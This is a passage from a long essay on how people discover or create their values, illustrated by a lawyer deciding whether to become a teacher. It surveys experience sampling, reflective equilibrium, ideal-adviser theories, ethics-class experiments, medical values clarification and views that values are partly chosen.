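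Some philosophers, including Anna Alexandrova, also reject the view that an experience's worth is the sum of its moments, and give more weight to how people reconstruct it afterwards. In *Lay intuitions about overall evaluations of experiences*, Cojuharenco (2007) tested what ordinary people think. Some participants listened to music, tasted chocolate or looked at pictures, rating each item and then the whole experience. Others earned money by guessing the overall rating and could ask a few questions first. They often asked about the ratings of single items, but also about the rater's character, the kind of experience, and features that only appear over the whole, such as the overall rhythm of the music. So most people do not think of an experience simply as a series of moments.

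Their guesses were not especially good, though. With the pictures, guessers were right 28 times out of 100, and would have been right 79 times if they had averaged the ratings of the single pictures. With chocolate, averaging did slightly worse than the guessers. These results give some support to people who trust averages, at least for simple experiences that last a few minutes. A year of teaching is less simple, because later months can change what the earlier ones meant, as when a difficult pupil passes an exam in June.

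Critics also complain that whoever chooses the questions has already decided what matters. White and Dolan's study supports this, since adding one kind of question moved work from near the bottom of the list to the top. Defenders can answer that this is a reason to ask more questions. A longer list is better, but it brings back a problem that recording was meant to solve. The lawyer can rate how enjoyable an hour of marking was mostly by reporting how it felt. To rate how worthwhile it was, she has to consult her beliefs about education and about herself, which may be out of date or flattering. Enjoyment ratings are therefore less prone to self-deception, but they also tell her less about her values.

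I would trust records most where a claim about values depends on a plain fact about experience. If the lawyer says she stays at the firm because she loves drafting contracts, a month of rating drafting a 2 is good evidence that she is wrong about her reason. If she says she stays because the work is important, the same ratings are hardly evidence against her claim.

### Does being asked change the answers?

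A person who answers the same questions dozens of times may start to answer them differently. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways this happens. In a survey of 706 American adults, people took 32 per cent less time to answer by the end of a week. Some of that is practice, but in another study the share of implausibly fast answers rose from 3 to 8 per cent over 49 prompts, which suggests some people had stopped reading the questions. People also tend to report stronger negative feelings in the first few days than later, for no apparent reason.

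When people's answers about their feelings change over time, it is usually hard to tell whether their lives have changed or only their answers, because nobody can check a feeling from outside. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, avoided this problem by studying movement, which a sensor can measure. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh and reported five times a day how long they had been sitting or active. The researchers randomly assigned each person to report on either the past two hours or the past five minutes. Over the week, the two-hour reports drifted modestly away from the sensor readings, while the five-minute reports showed no sign of drift. Reports of feelings may not follow the same pattern, but the result favours asking about a short, recent period.

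Prompting may also change the person being prompted. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, prompted 313 students either three or nine times a day for a week. The students became surer of what they were feeling, but their mood showed no overall trend, and the number of prompts made no difference to either. Being surer of her feelings would be a welcome side effect for someone trying to learn what she cares about. However, the researchers measured this by asking the students how easy it had been to rate their mood and how certain they were of the ratings, so the students may just have got used to the questions.

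Most of the earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues review also found that prompting left people's positive and negative feelings unchanged. In one exception, people low in depression became happier when prompted often, while people high in depression became happier only when prompted infrequently. A few studies of riskier topics found increases in what they measured, including drinking and suicidal thoughts among teenagers. The danger seems small for an ordinary record of working days, but someone who is already feeling low should be more careful.

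The lawyer's comparison is more exposed to shifts in how she uses the scale. If she starts recording at the firm and then moves to the school, her overly gloomy answers from the first few days will all count against the law. She can avoid this by practising for several days and discarding those answers. It is harder to guard against what Stone and colleagues call recalibration, in which an extreme experience changes what the numbers mean to a person. Suppose a lesson on Monday goes so badly that everything afterwards seems mild, and she gives marking a 3 instead of a 2. Her teaching average would rise from 3.125 to 3.5 and exceed her average for the law, although the marking felt no better.

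## The case for thinking it through

The lawyer's records don't show how much weight she should give purpose relative to enjoyment, so she has to settle that by thinking. Defenders of deliberation say most questions about what matters have to be settled this way, because someone always has to decide what an experience shows and what it leaves out.

### What reasoning can do that living cannot

A person's experience leaves out most of the people and animals her choices affect. Someone who records how she feels at lunch will learn how much she enjoys chicken, but her ratings would be the same however the chicken had lived. Trying out a job has the same limitation. If the lawyer teaches for a term, she will see what happens to her pupils, but if she stays at the firm, she may never meet the people whose jobs depend on the contracts she drafts. If those others matter to her, she has to find out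 about them and reason from what she learns.

Reasoning can also expose inconsistencies between judgements we make one at a time, often years apart. The philosopher Peter Singer compared two such judgements. Most people think they would have to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined their expensive clothes. Most of them also think it is fine to buy such clothes when the same money, given to a charity, could save a child abroad. A person could act on both judgements all her life and never notice a conflict. Once she sees them together, she has to find a difference that matters or give one of them up. The lawyer might similarly notice that she looks down on a colleague who stays only for the title, while the title is among her own reasons for staying.

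Finally, nobody should try certain ways of life just to find out what they are like. Some are too dangerous or can't be undone. Others harm other people, even if the person living that way is satisfied, as a slaveholder could have been. Reasoning lets people reject such lives in advance. This reasoning still depends on experience, but the experience can be someone else's. We know what heroin does to people because some have taken it.

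### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls described the best-known procedure for this kind of thinking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted principles for a just society, but a person can use the same method on her own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It goes roughly like this:

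1. Collect your considered judgements, meaning those you made when you were well informed, calm, and had nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also set aside judgements in which a person has little confidence.
2. Look for principles that fit these judgements, explain them, and extend them to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever seems less credible on reflection.
4. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and whatever psychology, economics and other fields have to say.
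5. Carry on until principles and judgements agree. Start again if something new upsets the agreement.

Someone who leaves out the fourth step, and makes only small corrections to her judgements, ends up with a more consistent version of what she already thought. Rawls called this a narrow equilibrium. In the wide version, which he favoured, she may change her mind about anything. He described even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points". He also doubted that anyone could finish, because the full method covers every plausible principle and every relevant argument. In practice, people can only follow it to some extent.

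The lawyer can't fully meet the first condition, because she stands to gain or lose from any conclusion about her own career. She can partly get round this by asking what she would think of a stranger in the same position.

Suppose she starts with the principle that she should take whichever job does more good. She tests it by imagining that she stays at the firm and gives away the difference between the two salaries, which could pay for several teachers in a poor country. Her principle implies that she should stay and donate, but she judges that this is not the useful life she had in mind.

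She has to either keep the principle and dismiss her judgement about the case, which philosophers call biting the bullet, or revise the principle. Suppose she revises it to say that she should do work in which she helps people she knows. She then tests the new principle on the lawsuit that would change the law for thousands of strangers. The principle gives the lawsuit no value, but she is sure that it would be worth doing. So she revises the principle again to say that the work itself should help people, whether or not she ever meets them. This fits both of her judgements, and it implies something she had not thought of, that legal work for a housing charity might suit her as well as teaching.

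On the wide version, she also has to ask why donating seemed inadequate. If it was because nobody would thank her, she may decide that her judgement deserves no weight and go back to her first principle. She might defend the new principle with a theory, for instance that people who only give money soon lose interest in the cause. The theory adds support if she bases it on research on donors, but if she believes it only because donating feels inadequate to her, she is counting one judgement twice. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, required background theories to have some independent support to avoid this double counting.

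A well-known weakness of the method is that a person who starts with bad judgements may only make them consistent. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, complained in 1979 that nobody had shown why a person's confidence in a moral belief should make the belief credible. Defenders reply that the wide version gives people many chances to discover a prejudice, and that no method can help someone who refuses to give one up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a person to a committed creationist, who can go through scientific procedures and still reach unreasonable findings. This is a fair defence, but it implies that the result depends partly on the starting point.

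The order of the cases can matter too. The entry cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The lawyer could work through her cases again on another day, in a different order. If she reaches a different principle, she should not treat either result as settled. Rawls accepted that one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium. It is also hard to check whether someone has followed the method correctly, because philosophers have seldom said exactly what it involves. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) found almost no earlier attempts to state it formally, and built a model of their own.

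### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt distrusted moral intuitions, so in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he proposed a test of desires that doesn't use them, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings to mind the relevant facts about something she wants, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on her desire. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it would survive this and irrational if it would fade. She does this without a therapist, and nobody may praise her, threaten her or tell her what is worth wanting, because that would introduce somebody else's values.

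Brandt expected some desires to fade, including those that rest on false beliefs, generalise from an untypical example, or have been exaggerated by early deprivation. Suppose the lawyer dreads living on a teacher's salary because her parents ran short of money when she was eight. Each time the dread comes, she goes through what the salary would pay for and how many months her savings would last. If the dread goes, she has learned that it depended on not attending to the facts. If it stays, by Brandt's test it is rational for her to want the higher income, even though the dread began in childhood.

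One problem with the test is that a vivid thought can change a desire without giving any reason to change it. If the lawyer pictured head lice in enough detail before every visit to a school, she might stop wanting to teach, but that would hardly show that teaching was not for her. A deeply ingrained prejudice might also survive any number of facts. So Brandt's procedure is good at finding desires that depend on ignorance, but much worse at showing that a person should live by the desires that remain.

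### The ideal adviser

Peter Railton changed the question slightly in *Facts and Values* (1986). He asked what a fully informed version of you, who made no errors of reasoning, would want you to want in your actual position. *Moral Realism*, which he published the same year, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them.

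It matters that the better-informed person is giving advice rather than choosing for herself. A version of the lawyer who already knew everything about schools would not need to spend a week watching lessons, but she would still want the actual lawyer, who knows very little about schools, to do so.

Accounts like these share a general form:

X is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value X after an idealizing process.

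A person's idealized values are what she would value after a process that might consist of learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, removing errors of reasoning, or making her judgements consistent. In Railton's version, valuing something at the end of this process means wanting her actual self to want or pursue it.

Two views of careful reflection are easy to confuse. The first is that reflection is good evidence of what is valuable, as a careful measurement is evidence of a length. The second is that reflection determines what is valuable, so that a thing is valuable for a person because she would end up valuing it if she reflected carefully. Reflective equilibrium is compatible with either view. Railton's account is of the second kind, and much of its appeal is that it lets a person be wrong about her own good without giving anyone else the authority to correct her. The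 lawyer could be mistaken about teaching, but only by the standard of what she herself would want if she knew more. It remains unsettled who or what decides which processes count as improvements, since brainwashing also changes what people value.

No one can consult such an adviser, but the idea is still of some practical use. The lawyer can ask which missing fact would be most likely to change her mind, and look for that one first.

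### Could one adviser know every life?

Two philosophers argued in the 1990s that the adviser is impossible even in principle. To say which life would be best for the lawyer, the adviser has to know what each would be like for her. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers two ways to learn this. The adviser could read reports of the different lives, but a report leaves out much of what it is like to live them. She could instead live each life herself, one after another, but the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who does not know what the wider society offers. Someone who remembers many other lives can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

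Connie Rosati added a difficulty about character in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How a life feels depends on the traits of the person living it, and different lives need different traits. Twenty years in court might make the lawyer quick, combative and fond of winning, while twenty years in a classroom might make her patient and glad when somebody else gets the answer. An adviser must have some character when she compares the two lives. A combative adviser will not fully appreciate the pleasures of the classroom, and a patient one may find the courtroom merely unpleasant. If she has neither character, it is unclear why the actual lawyer should care what she thinks.

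One reply is to imagine that the adviser has temporary amnesia, so that she lives each life without remembering the others and recovers all the memories at the end. This deals with the Amish case, since she would have lived that life without remembering any other. But she still has to compare the lives as a particular kind of person, so Rosati's difficulty remains. Sobel also doubted that someone who had just recovered memories of so many lives would be in a fit state to rank them.

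The lawyer could instead consult a panel of advisers, each of whom has lived only one of the lives. They would probably disagree, and the lawyer would need a rule for combining their views. Mill's majority rule had the same problem.

A more modest reply is that the adviser doesn't need full information. People do compare unlike lives, if imperfectly. Someone who grew up poor and became rich can say something useful about both, although she no longer feels about money as she did at fifteen. The lawyer only needs an adviser who knows more than she does about two or three options, which seems perfectly possible. Such an adviser could still guide her but could also be wrong, so the theory can no longer define what is good for the lawyer as what the adviser wants for her. I think Sobel and Rosati's objections defeat that definition but leave the practical advice to learn more before choosing largely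 intact.

### Does an ethics class change what people do?

None of this would help much if thinking about values had no effect on how people live, and there is some reason to suspect it doesn't. In earlier research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, including charitable giving and returning library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than others to say that eating meat is morally bad, but reported eating it about as often.

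*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Before the experiment, Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

About half of the students read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering that factory farming causes. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an eleven-minute film at home. The rest had a similar class on giving to charity. A few days later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

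The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, so they did not have to rely on what students said they ate. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks:

| Group | Purchases with meat, before class | Purchases with meat, after class |
|---|---|---|
| Meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| Charity | 52% | 52% |

Hardly any students seem to have become vegetarian. Many apparently just bought meat a little less often. In a separate test, the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat. Only a third of the vouchers were used, however, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

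The earlier study also did not assign students to groups entirely at random, and every teaching assistant who led a meat discussion was a vegetarian, so students might have been responding to the film or a likeable teacher rather than the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed these points with another 730 students. All of them studied meat ethics, half saw the film in class, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with a similar rise whether or not students saw the film. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, but stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students who had not taken the courses. The drop was about the same size whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

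The film's effect on purchases is harder to judge, because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students taking the courses. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among those who saw the film, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who did not. The drop without the film was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant among purchases of $4.99 or more. So reading and discussion alone probably changed what students bought, but the evidence is weaker than the overall result suggests.

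It is also unclear how long such changes last. The effect in the first study showed no sign of fading over several weeks, and the pandemic prevented a longer check in the second. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment with 215 economics students at Occidental College. Half the classes heard about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, and the other half heard about economic inequality. Among the students who heard about meat, it fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of purchases, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year. Among the other students, it stayed roughly constant.

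Students' choices and opinions both changed in these experiments, but the two were only loosely connected. In the first study, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat was −0.13. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, meat made up 20 per cent of purchases among students who thought it unethical and 26 per cent among those who did not. Some students may have changed their habits without changing their minds, and others may have done the reverse.

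The students' values may not have changed. Rachels's argument starts from the idea that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, which most students presumably accepted already. They may have noticed for the first time that this idea applied to their lunch, which would be a good example of reasoning exposing an inconsistency. Whether they ended up with better values depends on whether Rachels is right. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, but the students' receipts can't show whether those philosophers are correct.

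The charity group's result is a reason for caution. Students in that group read an article by Singer arguing that people should give to effective charities instead of spending on luxuries. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to avoid luxuries than the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. They may have resented the challenge, or seen more clearly how much they would have to give up.

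### Clarifying values before a medical decision

There are many more trials in medicine, because patients often face choices in which the best treatment depends on what they care about. In a values clarification exercise, a patient tries to work out what matters to her before she decides. She might list pros and cons, rank the features of each treatment, or divide a fixed number of points among them. In the most structured version, multicriteria decision analysis, she rates how much each feature matters to her, and a model calculates which treatment best fits her ratings.

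In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises, covering decisions from cancer screening to knee surgery. In the 11 trials with suitable figures, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice went against their stated values by 4 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 6). In 14 trials, people also felt less conflict about the decision, by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

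Multicriteria decision analysis produced the best match between values and choices, but partly because the exercise resembles the measure of success. The patient states her values, sees which option fits them, and counts as a success if she picks it. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may explain the advantage. They also caution that their main findings rely heavily on hypothetical decisions, such as those of adults who imagined that they had colon cancer.

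People can choose in line with their values without feeling clear about them. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise in which people rate sets of features that adapt to their earlier answers. Participants' choices fitted their values better, but they felt no clearer about what they valued and no less conflicted. So the lawyer should not assume that a weekend of thinking has failed because she still feels torn on Sunday night.

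A larger Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers complete decision aids, which combine facts about the options with help in clarifying values. Across 21 studies, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those receiving usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. But across 22 studies, they did not regret their decisions any less.

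These trials measure whether patients' choices match their values, and they provide very little evidence about whether the values themselves improve. In this research, "values" means anything that matters to a patient for the decision, including passing preferences and worries about fitting treatment around work. The researchers check each patient's choice against whatever values she states. To learn whether those values had improved, they would have to ask whether she still held them after hearing new arguments or living with the result. Some experiments also suggest that analysing one's reasons can distort a preference. If the lawyer had filled in such a form on the first day, it would have matched her to a job using the principle she gave up after considering a single case.

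## The case that values are partly made, not found

Several philosophers argue that people can learn a great deal about their values, but that eventually there is nothing more to learn and they have to decide what to care about. People who try out a job, record how it feels or reason about it usually assume instead that there is an answer to find. On that assumption, the lawyer either cares more about usefulness than about income or she doesn't, and she could find out which with a good enough method.

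### Three problems with deferring to an ideal self

On accounts like Railton's, a person's idealized values determine what is valuable for her, which seems to leave her nothing to decide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once held this view as a best guess, but came to doubt that it could give anyone an authoritative standard. His objections concern circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The circularity appears when we try to say which processes count as improvements and which, like brainwashing, do not. We can judge a way of telling the time by whether it tends to give the right answer. But on this view, a person's values have no right answer until the process has finished, so we can't choose the process for its accuracy. We could choose the process the lawyer would want if she were idealized, but we would first need to know which process would idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to saying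 that the best voting procedure is the one that would win a vote under the best voting procedure.

It is also not enough that she would approve of the process afterwards. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel containing no falsehoods would turn her into an egoist. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but someone who had been successfully brainwashed would say the same.

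The best way to avoid the circle is for the lawyer to start from the standards she has now. She trusts sleep, accurate information and time to think, so she can let a rested and better-informed version of herself choose the next improvement, and continue in small steps. But her present standards may conflict, and Carlsmith asks why her views about how to reflect should overrule everything else she cares about. If her favourite procedure implied that she should stop caring about her family, she could reasonably decide that the procedure was flawed.

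Even if the lawyer chooses a process, it might lead her to any of several sets of values, a problem called indeterminacy. People acquire many of their values by accident, depending on whom they meet and the order in which things happen to them. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Knowing everything might not remove such accidents. If the facts the lawyer knows now don't settle how to weigh income against usefulness, it is unclear why knowing all the facts would.

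Perhaps all the routes converge if the lawyer goes far enough, though nobody has shown that they do. A better reply is that some disagreement is harmless. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Similarly, the lawyer's possible ideal selves might disagree about the salary, but hardly any of them would want to spend her life eating bricks. She could still learn something if they all agreed that she cares too much about her title.

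The objection about passivity applies even if every process leads to the same answer. Suppose the lawyer's rule is to do whatever she would do with full information, and one day she has full information. Her rule is now to do whatever she decides to do, and she hasn't decided yet. She can decide only by making a choice that isn't an attempt to match some other choice.

A defender can avoid the loop by appealing to what the fully informed lawyer would desire instead of what she would decide. Desires simply arise, so she would only have to notice what she wanted. Carlsmith accepts that this avoids the loop, but thinks she would still have to decide whether to go along with those desires. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow such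 a self.

Carlsmith concludes that "you must actively create yourself". Ideal selves are still worth consulting, but the person consulting them decides how much authority they have. If nothing guides that decision, it is hard to see how it differs from tossing a coin, and Carlsmith admits to having no full answer. Part of the answer is that someone deciding what to live for is not indifferent between the options, unlike someone who settles a choice by tossing a coin.

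### How reflection could end in two places

Lukas Gloor describes what ideal reflection would involve in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay mainly about moral values, such as what doing good for others requires. Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is everything the person has available, and a strategy, which is how she uses it. Gloor's favourite environment is somewhere comfortable, such as a house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and no deadline. There, the person could talk to simulated philosophers, or watch copies of her younger self meet the same ideas in a different order. Before leaving, she would have to specify exactly what she values.

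Strategies for reflecting on one's values range from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy protects certain convictions from the start and reflects only on the rest. At the extreme, she has already made up her mind and doesn't need to reflect. Someone with an open-minded strategy learns as much as she can before committing herself. She eventually has to give an answer, so she must become more conservative as she goes on. If there were a correct answer, the right time to commit would be when she found it. Gloor doubts that there is one, and so thinks there is no single right time to commit.

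She also has to make many judgement calls about how to reflect. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her thinking, but if she brings people she loves, she may drift towards their values. She has to choose what order to hear arguments in. She could enhance her mind or have new kinds of experience, but would then have to decide whether to trust the person she had become. With the outside world paused, nobody urgently needs her help, so she may care less about urgent causes than she would at home. She also has to decide when to stop, and Gloor imagines someone who enters a simulation to learn about pleasure and is still there centuries later.

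The lawyer's imagined cases show how order alone could matter. She started with the principle that she should take whichever job does more good. Say that, out of ten, she trusts this principle at 5, and trusts her feeling that staying at the firm and donating isn't the useful life she had in mind at 6. Say also that her trust in a principle rises by 2 whenever it fits a judgement she already holds. (Gloor mentions a similar model, in which people become more attached to their principles each time they bring their views into balance.) She then considers the same two cases in different orders:

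| Run | First case | Second case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Donating: her feeling (6) outweighs the principle (5), so she decides that she should help people she knows | The lawsuit that would help thousands of strangers: she is sure it is worth doing, so she decides that the work itself should help people, known to her or not | She leaves for a school or a housing charity |
| B | The lawsuit: the principle fits her judgement and rises to 7 | Donating: the principle (7) outweighs her feeling (6) | She stays at the firm and donates |

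She has the same facts in both runs. At the end of run A, she could reconsider whether the lawsuit should have raised her trust in the principle she had already dropped. But that depends on how much more she should trust a principle because it matches her views, which is another judgement call.

If equally good runs kept reaching different conclusions, her values would be under-defined, meaning that even someone who knew everything about her could not pick out one set of values as hers. The same would be true if she finished fully informed and still felt undecided. But different conclusions alone don't prove that her values are under-defined. A rushed weekend of thinking could produce different answers even if her values were definite, just as a bad thermometer gives different readings of the same temperature. The philosophers whose judgements varied with the order of the cases may just have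 been reasoning badly. Nobody can run Gloor's ideal procedure, so we can only guess whether the differences would persist.

Under-defined values are often harmless because the unsettled part doesn't affect what a person does. The lawyer's title gives her no reason to stay in either run, so she can disregard it even if nothing settles whether she should leave.

Gloor points out that if she stays open-minded for as long as possible to be safe, she is relying on her own ability to design the reflection. If she can be trusted with that, perhaps she can also be trusted to decide that she cares about children, a subject she has had far more practice with. One reader objected that nobody should form convictions that a later argument might overturn. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than strong confidence that you won't change your mind, and that people with convictions do occasionally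 change theirs.

Waiting makes sense if she doesn't yet understand her options, but less sense if she is waiting for the choice to stop feeling arbitrary, because it may always feel that way.

### Changing one's values on purpose

If people create some of their values, we need an account of how they do it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) starts with a dilemma she adapts from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values a person already has, they have only worked out what they were already committed to. If it doesn't, they seem to have acquired it by accident. Either way, they haven't given themselves a new value.

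Callard's solution is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value that she only partly grasps. For example, a student might take a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. She pinches herself to stay awake at concerts and tries to please her teacher, which a music lover wouldn't need to do. Callard calls her reason for listening proleptic, meaning that it has two sides. One appeals to the person she is now, who wants a good grade, and the other is the value of music, which she will fully appreciate only later. She goes to the concert because of her present desires, but whether she is doing well depends on the standards of the person she is trying to become.

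The lawyer might teach her weekly class at first because she likes being thanked, with only a vague sense that teaching has more to offer.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain such cases. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside and clearing his mind. As running became easier, he found more in it to enjoy, and he came to love it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, though they changed along the way. He adds that people constantly pursue goals they can't fully describe. This explanation is simpler, and it seems to cover the music student too. But it doesn't refute Callard's main observation that people can work towards valuing something before they understand what is good about it. The student makes herself into someone who cares about music, though she doesn't invent its value.

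Ruth Chang gives choice a larger role. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang 2009), she argues that some reasons are given to us and that we create others by an act of will. She doubts that psychology and circumstances fully explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013), her example is a partner, Harry, who needs a kidney. Your reasons may allow you to commit yourself to Harry without requiring it. If you do, you make his need a special reason for you to give him one of your kidneys. Chang compares this to inventing a word, which has its meaning because you decided it does.

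Suppose the lawyer is good at explaining things, and her reasons leave her free to choose either career. On Chang's view, she can commit to treating this talent as a reason to teach, and her commitment makes it a stronger reason than it was. Chang (2021) says in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* that an exact double who didn't make this commitment would have less reason to teach.

One worry is that anyone who can create a reason at will can also cancel it after one bad lesson. Chang accepts that people can withdraw their commitments, but notes that doing so may have downsides. Their original reasons for committing may remain, and other people may have come to rely on the commitment.

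Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that ordinary theories of rational choice cover the largest decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared these theories to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She called the smallest decisions picking, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup, and the largest opting. When a person opts, she knowingly makes a choice that will change who she is and that she can't take back, and the life she turned down stays on her mind.

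Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who put off having children because his friends had become boring as parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He approved of a result he would once have disliked, and neither judgment is neutral. People who choose a way of life also choose some of the values by which they will later judge it.

She also noticed that people often drift into a new life by small steps without facing the decision. The lawyer isn't opting if she takes a term's leave. But if she keeps extending it until no firm will have her back, she will have made an irreversible choice without noticing when she made it.

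### Inventing and discovering at once

In *Emotional Reason* (2001), the philosopher Bennett Helm argues that people both invent and discover their values when they deliberate. The two seem incompatible, because if the lawyer is free to choose what she values, it is hard to see what she could discover.

Helm's solution starts from the view that to value something is largely to have emotions about it that fit together. If the lawyer values being useful to tenants, she hopes they will win, is relieved when they do, and is angry when a landlord cheats them. Her judgements about what matters belong to the same pattern, and Helm gives neither emotion nor judgement priority. She partly invents the value, because judging that this work matters, and paying attention to it for that reason, can lead her to feel these emotions. She also partly discovers it, because her emotions can resist her judgement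 and give her a reason to revise it.

This helps when she judges that usefulness matters but is bored whenever she works for poor clients. She can try to change the feeling, perhaps by getting to know the clients better. If she is still bored after a year of honest effort, she has good reason to think she doesn't value this kind of usefulness. But because neither her judgment nor her feeling has priority, there is no general rule for deciding whether a year is long enough.

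### Can people be wrong about values they have made?

All these views allow for some kinds of mistake, even if people make their values. Carlsmith's simplest example is a man devoted to the happiness of his puppy, which is really an unconscious robot. He would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. Gloor adds that people can misunderstand their options or reflect in a way that depends on a false belief. For example, someone might never form her own views because she assumes that experts will eventually agree on the right ones. If she would change her approach on learning that they won't, she is making a mistake by her own standards.

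Callard thinks aspirants often can't tell how well they are doing, so they rely on teachers and others who already appreciate the value they are trying to acquire. That is reasonable for music, but a cult recruit also relies on people who already appreciate the cult's values, and may later be just as grateful as a music student. Later approval is therefore no better a test here than it was for the novel that turns its readers into egoists.

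Chang holds that creating a reason can't be a mistake of reasoning, because no reasons guide it, though other people may think it silly. But once the lawyer has created a reason to teach, she makes a mistake if she ignores it. Given reasons still apply too, and Chang suggests that a father who fails to commit himself to his child may be irrational.

A realist, who thinks that some things are valuable whatever anyone wants, will say that Carlsmith and Gloor don't allow for enough error about values. Carlsmith concedes that someone could coherently want to maximise suffering without making a mistake by her own standards. The realist thinks she is still mistaken, because suffering is bad. The realist can also explain why careful people reach different conclusions, since some of them may have missed the truth. Gloor, who compares moral views to mountains, admits that what look like separate hills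 may be the foot of one mountain too big to recognise.

The realist might be right, so perhaps the lawyer should keep reflecting in case there is an answer to find. Gloor thinks this is a good argument for someone with no convictions, because they have nothing to lose. But someone who already cares deeply about a cause would lose something important to her if she set it aside, so her decision should depend on how likely she thinks realism is.

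The disagreement matters less for the lawyer's choice than for someone who wants to maximise suffering. A realist can agree that law and teaching are both good lives and that neither ranks above the other for her. Chang favours a mixed view, in which some reasons come from the value of things and others from the will.

### Reliability and authorship

If values are partly made, a method's reliability matters only for questions that have a right answer, such as whether marking bores the lawyer or whether she would miss the money. For other questions, she has to consider authorship, meaning whether she made the decision herself, knew what she was doing, and could stand by how she reached it.

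A choice can be reliable without being her own. A careers test might accurately predict which job would satisfy her most, but if she simply obeyed it, she would be letting someone else decide how much satisfaction counts. Conversely, a vow to become a teacher, made at midnight after a terrible week, would be entirely her own but badly informed.

Reviewing her cases again in a different order can help her tell which kind of question she faces. If she keeps getting the same answer, she has probably learned something about herself, unless every attempt shares the same bias. If the answers still differ after she has checked the facts, she has some reason to stop searching and commit to one.

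She might do this too early, because deciding it is all up to her is easier than working out what her family can live on. Gloor suggests checking whether she could explain the opposing view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. If she can explain why a contented colleague stays at the firm, in terms the colleague would accept, and she still wants to leave, she probably understands the choice well enough to make it.

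## Can you judge a life you have not lived?

The lawyer has worked at the firm for years, so she can explain why a contented colleague stays. But she has never taught, and her picture of a teacher's life comes from her imagination and what other people tell her. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) argues that imagination and other people's accounts are not enough for some of the largest choices. Paul's argument is also a problem for people who would rather learn by trying.

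### Paul's argument

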